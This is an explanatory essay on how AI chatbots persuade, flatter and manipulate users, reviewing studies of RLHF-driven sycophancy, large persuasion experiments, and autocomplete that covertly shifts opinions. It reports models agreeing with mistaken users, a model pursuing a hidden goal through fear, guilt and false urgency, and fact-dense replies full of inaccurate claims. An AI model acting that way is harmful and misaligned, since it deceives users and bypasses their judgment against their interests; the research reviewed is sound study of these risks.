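# Understanding one's own motivations and vulnerabilities when using AI systems

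## What happens when an AI system persuades, advises or flatters someone?

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to settle arguments, think through decisions and sometimes for company. The answers can change what a person believes or does, and how much they do so depends partly on the system and partly on the person. A *motivation* here means whatever a person wants from a conversation, whether or not they are aware of it, such as being right or avoiding an hour of reading. A *vulnerability* is a trait, state or habit that makes someone easier to influence against their own interests. For example, a person may want reassurance after a bad day, which is an ordinary motivation, and be too tired that evening to check the answer, which is a vulnerability.

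Suppose a woman believes a colleague presented her work as his own in a meeting. Late that night, she describes the meeting to a chatbot and asks whether she should confront him.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers have trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could follow the text so far. The chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. That text includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages, in some products a few stored notes about the user, and finally her question. Her wording therefore affects the probabilities. "He stole my work again, I should say something, shouldn't I?" makes different replies likely than "We both worked on this and he presented it. What are my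 options?" In both cases, the model has only her account of the meeting.

A model that only predicts text makes a poor assistant, so developers adjust it further. One common method is *training on human ratings*, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. Developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

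Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this procedure does to a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the most widely used version, the scores r of two answers A and B predict the raters' choice like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the idealised case, training then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

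Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose the answer that agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score agreement about 0.4 higher, which multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5 at β = 1. If the original model agreed with the mistake in 30% of its answers, the adjusted model agrees in 39% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5.

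Optimising for raters' preferences also favours correction when raters prefer it. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict those preferences, on factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the top-scoring reply from a batch made agreement with the error more common on those questions and less common on the others.

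How much raters favour agreement is less clear than the usual account suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices. They subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The margins were small, at 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often largest where the user was right. But the results differed widely for questions like the woman's. When users made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers, but was slightly negative in a collection from annotators in five countries. The preference for agreement apparently depends a lot on who does the rating and what the organisers ask of them.

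### Advice, persuasion, flattery and manipulation

*Advice* is a recommendation about what to do, meant to serve the asker's own goals. The chatbot might ask the woman what outcome she wants, go through her options (a private conversation, a note to her manager, letting it go) and recommend one.

*Persuasion* means changing someone's beliefs or actions by giving reasons or evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Suppose an AI system tells a woman, "Talk to him alone first. He may not realise how it looked, and you can still go to your manager afterwards." She knows the man, so she can judge whether the first reason is plausible.

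Flattery would sound more like "You've been incredibly patient, and your instincts about people are clearly excellent." Nothing in her message supports the claim about her instincts. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for an AI system's broader tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. If the work really was hers, a reply that agrees with her is accurate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

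*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses people's judgment of the reasons by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. The AI system might invent a statistic about employees who stay silent and lose promotions, or it might bring up her earlier remark that her father used to call her a pushover and ask whether she wants to prove him right.

Usage of these terms varies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and "rational persuasion" for the reasoned kind. It also defines manipulation as deliberate, which is hard to apply to a chatbot because people dispute whether language models have intentions. A definition based on how the influence works avoids that dispute. The study's distinction between process harm and outcome harm is more useful. If the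 invented statistic pushes the woman into a conversation that resolves the tension, there is no outcome harm, but there is still process harm because the reply bypassed her judgment.

Real replies mix these categories. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations between five language models and users seeking information or advice, starting from questions on Reddit. They then used one of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search the replies for 40 persuasion techniques. It detected at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, although the main set-up didn't instruct the models to persuade. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of replies. Among popular human comments on the same posts, 63% used at least one technique and 23% appealed to logic.

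The figure is close to 100% partly because the list of techniques includes encouragement and logical argument. A reply that gave the woman one good reason to wait until Monday would count. The users were also simulated, so the figures don't measure whether anyone's mind changed. But they suggest that a person who asks a chatbot for advice will almost always get some argument with it.

### Two routes to a changed mind

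*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives the best-known account of two ways a message can persuade. On the *central route*, people think through the arguments and are persuaded by their merits. On the *peripheral route*, they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments, without examining the content. The model assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot scrutinise everything. How much they scrutinise a message depends on their motivation and ability, and most cases fall between the two extremes.

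In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 students a recording that argued for a compulsory exam before graduation. Some students believed the exam might start the following year, others in ten years. Some heard strong arguments with statistics, others weak ones based on quotation and personal opinion. The researchers attributed the recording either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would not responded mainly to the source.

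The groups were small, about 18 students each, and the result for the source only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Strong arguments also made the speaker seem more expert, a finding that bears on chatbots. Students who heard them rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale, against 4.9 for the other students. That gap was bigger than the one between the professor's commission and the high-school class.

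*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots can work by both routes at once. They supply reasons and counterarguments in fluent, confident, personalised prose that readers may take as a sign of expertise. Fluency is at least weak evidence that a human writer knows the subject, but it is much weaker evidence for a chatbot because its mistakes are as fluent as its correct answers.

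Persuasion through either the central or the peripheral route can be honest or manipulative. Trusting a qualified doctor is a sensible use of a cue, and someone who carefully weighs fabricated evidence has still been deceived. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that effortful thinking can be biased by the attitude a person started with. The woman has every reason to think hard about her own job, but she may spend that effort building the case she already favours. Where she lacks the knowledge to judge a claim, such as one about her company's grievance procedure, the confident tone may persuade her. According to the model, changes of mind that come from weighing arguments last longer and predict behaviour better than those that come from cues.

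### Computers as social partners

A chatbot's tone matters partly because people may not treat it purely as a tool, a concern that goes back to ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program searched each sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces. It could answer a sentence beginning "I am" with "How long have you been", followed by the user's own words. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because when a therapist responds to news of a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the speaker assumes the question has a purpose and not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum argued that speakers themselves supplied the sense of being understood. Some people wanted privacy while they confided in the program, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why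 People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues built a research programme on the observation, called "computers are social actors". In one experiment a computer tutored participants, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the tutor on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The first group seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of how people respond to chatbots, notes that such effects appeared even in people who denied that computers deserved social treatment.

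The original comparison had ten people per group, and its result did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023) repeated it with 132 participants in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The average was 5.7 in both conditions. Perhaps people respond socially only to technology that is still new. Or, as Heyselaar acknowledges, today's participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both.

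Chatbots differ from a grey desktop machine, but *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the effect should still apply to them because they are new and give richer social cues. The evidence mostly supports this, within limits. Carrillo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small but reliable effect, stronger on trust and rapport than on behaviour. Another meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), found that people can behave towards artificial agents much as they do towards humans, but show less moral concern for them. So the woman may well talk to the chatbot much as she would to a friend without believing that it is one.

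### How researchers measure attitude change

To find out whether a conversation moved anyone, researchers usually measure *attitude change*: the shift in a person's rating of a claim, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Suppose 200 people read about the stolen presentation and rate the claim "She should confront him". Chance decides who then talks to a chatbot that argues for confrontation and who reads a neutral text. Afterwards everyone rates the claim again. The figures are invented:

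| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with chatbot | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Neutral text | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The effect of the conversation is 12 − 3 = 9 points. Without the second group, a researcher would have attributed all 12 points to the chatbot, including the change that comes from thinking about the question twice or guessing what the study is for. An average of 9 could mean that everyone moved 9 points further than they otherwise would have, or that a quarter of them moved 36 points further and the rest were unaffected.

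How persuasive an AI system appears in a study depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, that group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the difference measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral text instead, with 835 Americans and ten political questions. Personalised texts from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, moved people no more than the neutral text did. Training a much smaller model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by about three tenths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary. Carrillo and colleagues asked participants how much the conversation had altered their views, which captures only the change people noticed.

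### An argument in four premises

The case for studying one's own motivations and vulnerabilities before relying on these systems rests on four premises:

1. AI systems respond to what users reveal of their wishes.
2. People misjudge their own motives and their openness to influence.
3. Others may gain from the result.
4. Knowing this would change how people behave.

If all four hold, people who understand what they want from a chatbot and where they are vulnerable should be harder to influence against their interests.

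When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user immediately before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The users were synthetic and each test covered a single reply, so the size of the effect in long real conversations is uncertain.

The participants who denied treating computers socially provide only weak evidence for the second point, because a person can be wrong about whether they were polite to a machine and still be right about whether it changed their mind.

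It is easy to show that the third premise could be true. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal through its instructions, and any company that deploys a chatbot can do the same for its own commercial reasons. The argument would be weaker without this premise but would still hold, because a sycophantic reply can lead the woman into a disastrous confrontation even if nobody benefits.

The practical conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. Weizenbaum thought that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". Research on advertising and influence suggests something similar. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or examine it more closely, as when followers learn that an influencer took money for a recommendation.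 Yet Nass's participants were apparently polite to the machine even though they used computers daily and many wrote their own programs. The woman might know that chatbots tend to flatter and that she wants to hear she is right, and still find the reply convincing at eleven at night.

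## How far can AI systems change what people think and do?

In the largest experiments so far, chatbots that argued for a political position moved people about 10 points towards it on a 100-point scale, usually in under 15 minutes. Most of that shift faded within months. Researchers have also used chatbots to persuade people to sign petitions and give small sums to charity, but they know much less about what happens when people aren't paid to have the conversation.

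### The size of the shift

The most detailed measurements come from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Their three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side of an issue to argue for and measured how much participants' attitudes changed compared with a control group. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

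The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. About two thirds of the effect may be possible without a conversation. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved people 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved people 3.6 points more. A conversation lets the model answer objections, but it also contains more material, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

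A month after talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

Those experiments concerned policies, while *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*) tested persuasion about candidates. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points, perhaps because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about their candidates. Even so, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects in these experiments at several times those of typical political ads.

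### Why dense claims persuade while accuracy falls

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to see which changes added most to the effect:

| Change | Extra attitude change (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
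| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the 3.5 points presumably came from OpenAI's further training of the later one. The third row shows the effect of training specifically for persuasion. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This resembles training on human ratings, except that it rewards belief change instead of raters' approval. This method made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, but commercial models gained only about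 0.6 points.

Personalisation made the models at most a point more persuasive. Some models received the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and others also learned from details such as age, gender and party. The small effect weakens the common fear that a system will find the argument each person can't resist, at least in a nine-minute chat about politics. The result may not hold for a chatbot that stores months of someone's private conversations, since it has far more information to work with.

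Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight sets of instructions based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences through sympathetic questions. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change.

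But many of the claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the 466,769 claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to focus on facts, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up.

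The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade better, even though they can be more dramatic. When researchers explicitly told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model under pressure to keep producing facts makes false claims because it eventually runs out of reliable ones.

### Contests with human persuaders

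For several years the evidence suggested that AI systems and people were about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang's 2023 analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference. It covered robot journalists and virtual assistants as well as chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* considered only language models and found them more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference.

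That second average comes from 12 estimates in only seven studies, and the results varied widely. Seven of the estimates came from single written messages, and most of the 12 came from GPT-3, GPT-4 or closely related models. So the average is weak evidence of what current models can do in conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. People recruited online discussed UK policies by text without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Ordinary online workers shifted participants' views by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI models shifted them by about 13 points.

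The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

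The gap narrowed when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

The AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from the number of claims it makes. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, length would then be a peripheral cue. The data can't establish which of these explanations hold, so the success of fact-heavy replies doesn't show that anyone weighed the facts.

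The contest also favoured the AI in some ways. The platform stopped people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to convince, and a friend or family doctor might do much better.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The overview draws on dozens of the institute's own studies, with over 80,000 participants, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

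The contest has the longest follow-up so far. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation apparently has a small lasting effect, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

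In those contests, the researchers told their models to persuade with information. Google DeepMind's nine experiments tested a model, Gemini 3 Pro, that also had instructions to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to talk to it. Some discussed a public policy, while others divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one or chose between two invented food supplements.

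In every conversation, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards the risky fund. For one group, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. For another, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

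The researchers distinguished *propensity*, how often a model's replies contain a manipulative technique, from *efficacy*, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards. They measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of replies contained at least one technique when the model had instructions to manipulate. Without those instructions the figure was 8.8%, so a hidden goal was apparently enough to produce some manipulation, mostly appeals to fear or guilt and disparagement of other groups.

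More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no clear difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had, but no better at reversing one or getting people to stake their bonus money. On health, the manipulative version reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them.

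A company that only counted manipulative replies could therefore badly misjudge their effect. Efficacy is also an imperfect measure, because it counts people who changed their minds for good reasons along with those the model manipulated. Results for participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from British volunteers may not apply elsewhere. Averages also hide differences between individuals within a country.

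### From attitudes to actions

Moving a rating slider takes little effort, so a change in ratings may not lead to action. Most research measures only ratings. Of the 12 estimates in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, ten were of attitudes, one of intentions and one of behaviour.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. In the first of two experiments, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and in the second by 19.7 points.

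Talking to an AI system also changed how much people donated. In the last of the experiments with human experts, 18 professional canvassers competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for over seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude about 21 pence more. The researchers could no longer detect either effect when they offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later.

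In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of eight for getting people to sign, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Prompting people to plan how and when they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

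Part of the explanation is that different people responded. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So a chatbot can affect what people do without changing their minds, by helping them act on a wish they already have. The woman who suspects her colleague may need no convincing that he took credit for her work. If the chatbot offers to draft an opening line for nine o'clock tomorrow, that might be enough to get her to confront him.

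Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the correlations across versions of the chatbot (15 in one experiment and eight in the other), not across individuals, so their result doesn't show that a person's opinions and actions are unrelated. The eight strategies also differed fairly little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The result is still a good reason not to rank chatbots by attitude change alone.

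### Would anyone have these conversations unpaid?

The main objection to all these figures is that few people outside a study will spend ten minutes debating policy with an AI designed to change their mind. AISI accepts that it is unclear how many would do so voluntarily. Tadepalli goes further, arguing that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, so its effects should be visible, but finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*.

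Exposure matters so much because even a very persuasive chatbot has little effect on average opinion if few people talk to it. In a hypothetical campaign, a chatbot moves everyone it talks to by 10 points, but only one voter in 200 agrees to talk, so the average shift across the electorate is 0.05 points. An advert that moves its viewers by half a point but reaches 40% of voters produces an average shift of 0.2 points, four times as much.

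Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for conventional campaigning. They based this on two survey experiments and assumptions about the cost of getting voters into a conversation. However, they judged conventional methods much easier to expand. Their experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and found it about as persuasive as ordinary campaign ads. A more persuasive model would lower the cost, but it wouldn't by itself bring in more people willing to talk.

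The objection is stronger against a campaign that has to find an audience than against chatbots that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, and some of them ask about politics. The woman with the stolen presentation started the conversation herself, on a subject she cares about, and nobody had to pay her to stay. People may also absorb a view from an AI system's writing suggestions without any debate.

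But in everyday use, a chatbot is usually not instructed to persuade anyone to take a particular side. The 10-point figure measures what a model can do when it is given that task, so it is a poor estimate of how everyday advice affects the person who asked for it.

### Persuasion towards the truth, and away from it

Persuasion by an AI system isn't always harmful. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A version of GPT-4 then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would hardly affect such beliefs because they met deep personal needs. Many participants had apparently never had anyone answer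 their actual reasons for believing.

AI systems can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, but telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs.

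Whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed depends heavily on whether the claims are true. It also depends on what the conversation replaces, since much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading too. Listeners' own judgment offers little protection against false claims. In the contests with human experts, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was linked just as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

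## Do people notice that they have been influenced?

People often don't notice that they have been influenced. In the largest experiments on the question, participants' opinions moved towards the position of an AI writing assistant, yet most said its suggestions were balanced and had not affected their thinking.

A person can fail to notice an attempt to influence them, fail to notice that their opinion has changed, or notice both and still not correct for the influence. Suppose the woman whose colleague presented her work writes to her manager in an email program that finishes her sentences. She may not notice that its suggestions all favour making a formal complaint. She may notice, but believe she had always meant to complain. Or she may realise that the suggestions persuaded her and send the email anyway. A label that reveals the slant could help someone who hasn't noticed it, but it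 does little for someone who already knows about it and is still swayed by it.

### Why introspection is a poor guide

In the classic study, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when asked directly. The preference for the right may be specific to that display, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites many studies in which people preferred the middle.

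In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. The students could recall most of the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

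Those reasons may have been true. Going by the averages, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the word pair, and none of them could tell which half they were in. The influence shows up only when they are compared with students who never saw the pair. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot changed her mind has the same problem, because she can't observe what she would have thought without it.

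Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their reactions by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing the cause. To test this, they gave students a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact, and readers who hadn't seen it predicted almost exactly the same effect. If the theory is right, people report an influence accurately when it is conspicuous and seems a likely cause. They should therefore recognize the influence of a chatbot that argued with them for ten minutes more easily than that of a program that finished a few of their sentences.

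People can also forget that they ever thought differently. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' views on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between schools to integrate them racially. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups with a well-prepared peer who secretly worked for the researchers and argued against the students' views. Most supporters of busing became opponents. When the researchers asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that these could be checked, the former supporters, on average, remembered having been opposed. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their position.

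The 1977 results warrant caution because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also don't rule out that people could detect such influences, for instance if someone alerted them to watch for one as it happened. But they cast doubt on both "it changed my mind" and "it didn't affect me", which is a problem for any study that only asks participants how much a chatbot influenced them.

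### Seeing the influence on everyone else

People are quicker to see distorted judgment in others than in themselves, a pattern called the *bias blind spot*. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three surveys in which people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport. Any one student could be right, but a class can't be less biased on average than its average member.

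In a follow-up in the same paper, participants who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective, even after reading how a bias could have affected those ratings. In the final study, participants judged a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result to be biased, but not their own similar explanation.

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) attributes the blind spot partly to misplaced trust in introspection. People look inward for signs of bias and find none, because bias mostly works outside awareness. They also assume that they see things as they are, and so conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. The woman could sincerely search her thoughts for any effect of the email program, find nothing and take that as evidence that there was none.

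In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a related pattern, the *third-person effect*, in which people believe that a media message influences others more than themselves. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry and the third-person effect* (2026) traces it to self-centred and over-optimistic thinking and notes that researchers have found it in many settings.

Nisbett and Wilson describe something similar from a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter. People who took a dummy pill tolerated four times as much electric current as others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. When the researchers told participants this, they typically found the idea interesting and thought many people probably reacted that way, but that they themselves had not, as far as they could tell.

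The evidence on AI is thin and not entirely consistent. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, analysed 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people recognised that they too were easily influenced. Perhaps years of publicity about fake images have made people more modest. But the questionnaires measured beliefs about influence rather than actual influence, and findings about misinformation may not apply to conversations with a chatbot.

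In a better test, people would predict how far a chatbot will move them and how far it will move others, and researchers would then measure the actual shifts. If people predicted 3 points for themselves and 9 for everyone else, and the average shift turned out to be 9, they would have been right about others but would have underestimated their own susceptibility. No published study seems to have done this. The belief that people underestimate their own susceptibility to chatbots is therefore based on older research and on studies in which researchers ask people about the influence afterwards.

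### An autocomplete with an opinion

Much of the best evidence of that second kind comes from studies of writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while the others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had covertly prompted to argue for one side.

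People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on what people wrote was largest among those who wrote quickly, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, so convenience explained only part of it.

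Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. A third of the first group thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of the second. The researchers hadn't recorded anyone's opinion in advance, so at the end they asked people what they had believed before the study. Even those recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, an effect similar to but weaker than that in the students who misremembered their views on busing.

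Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, committing to their hypotheses and methods in advance.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another used an autocomplete based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey with the question about testing hidden among unrelated ones.

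The autocomplete shifted people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with those who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded opinions weeks beforehand, so they didn't have to rely on memory. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. People with the assistant again moved towards its position, while the control group didn't move.

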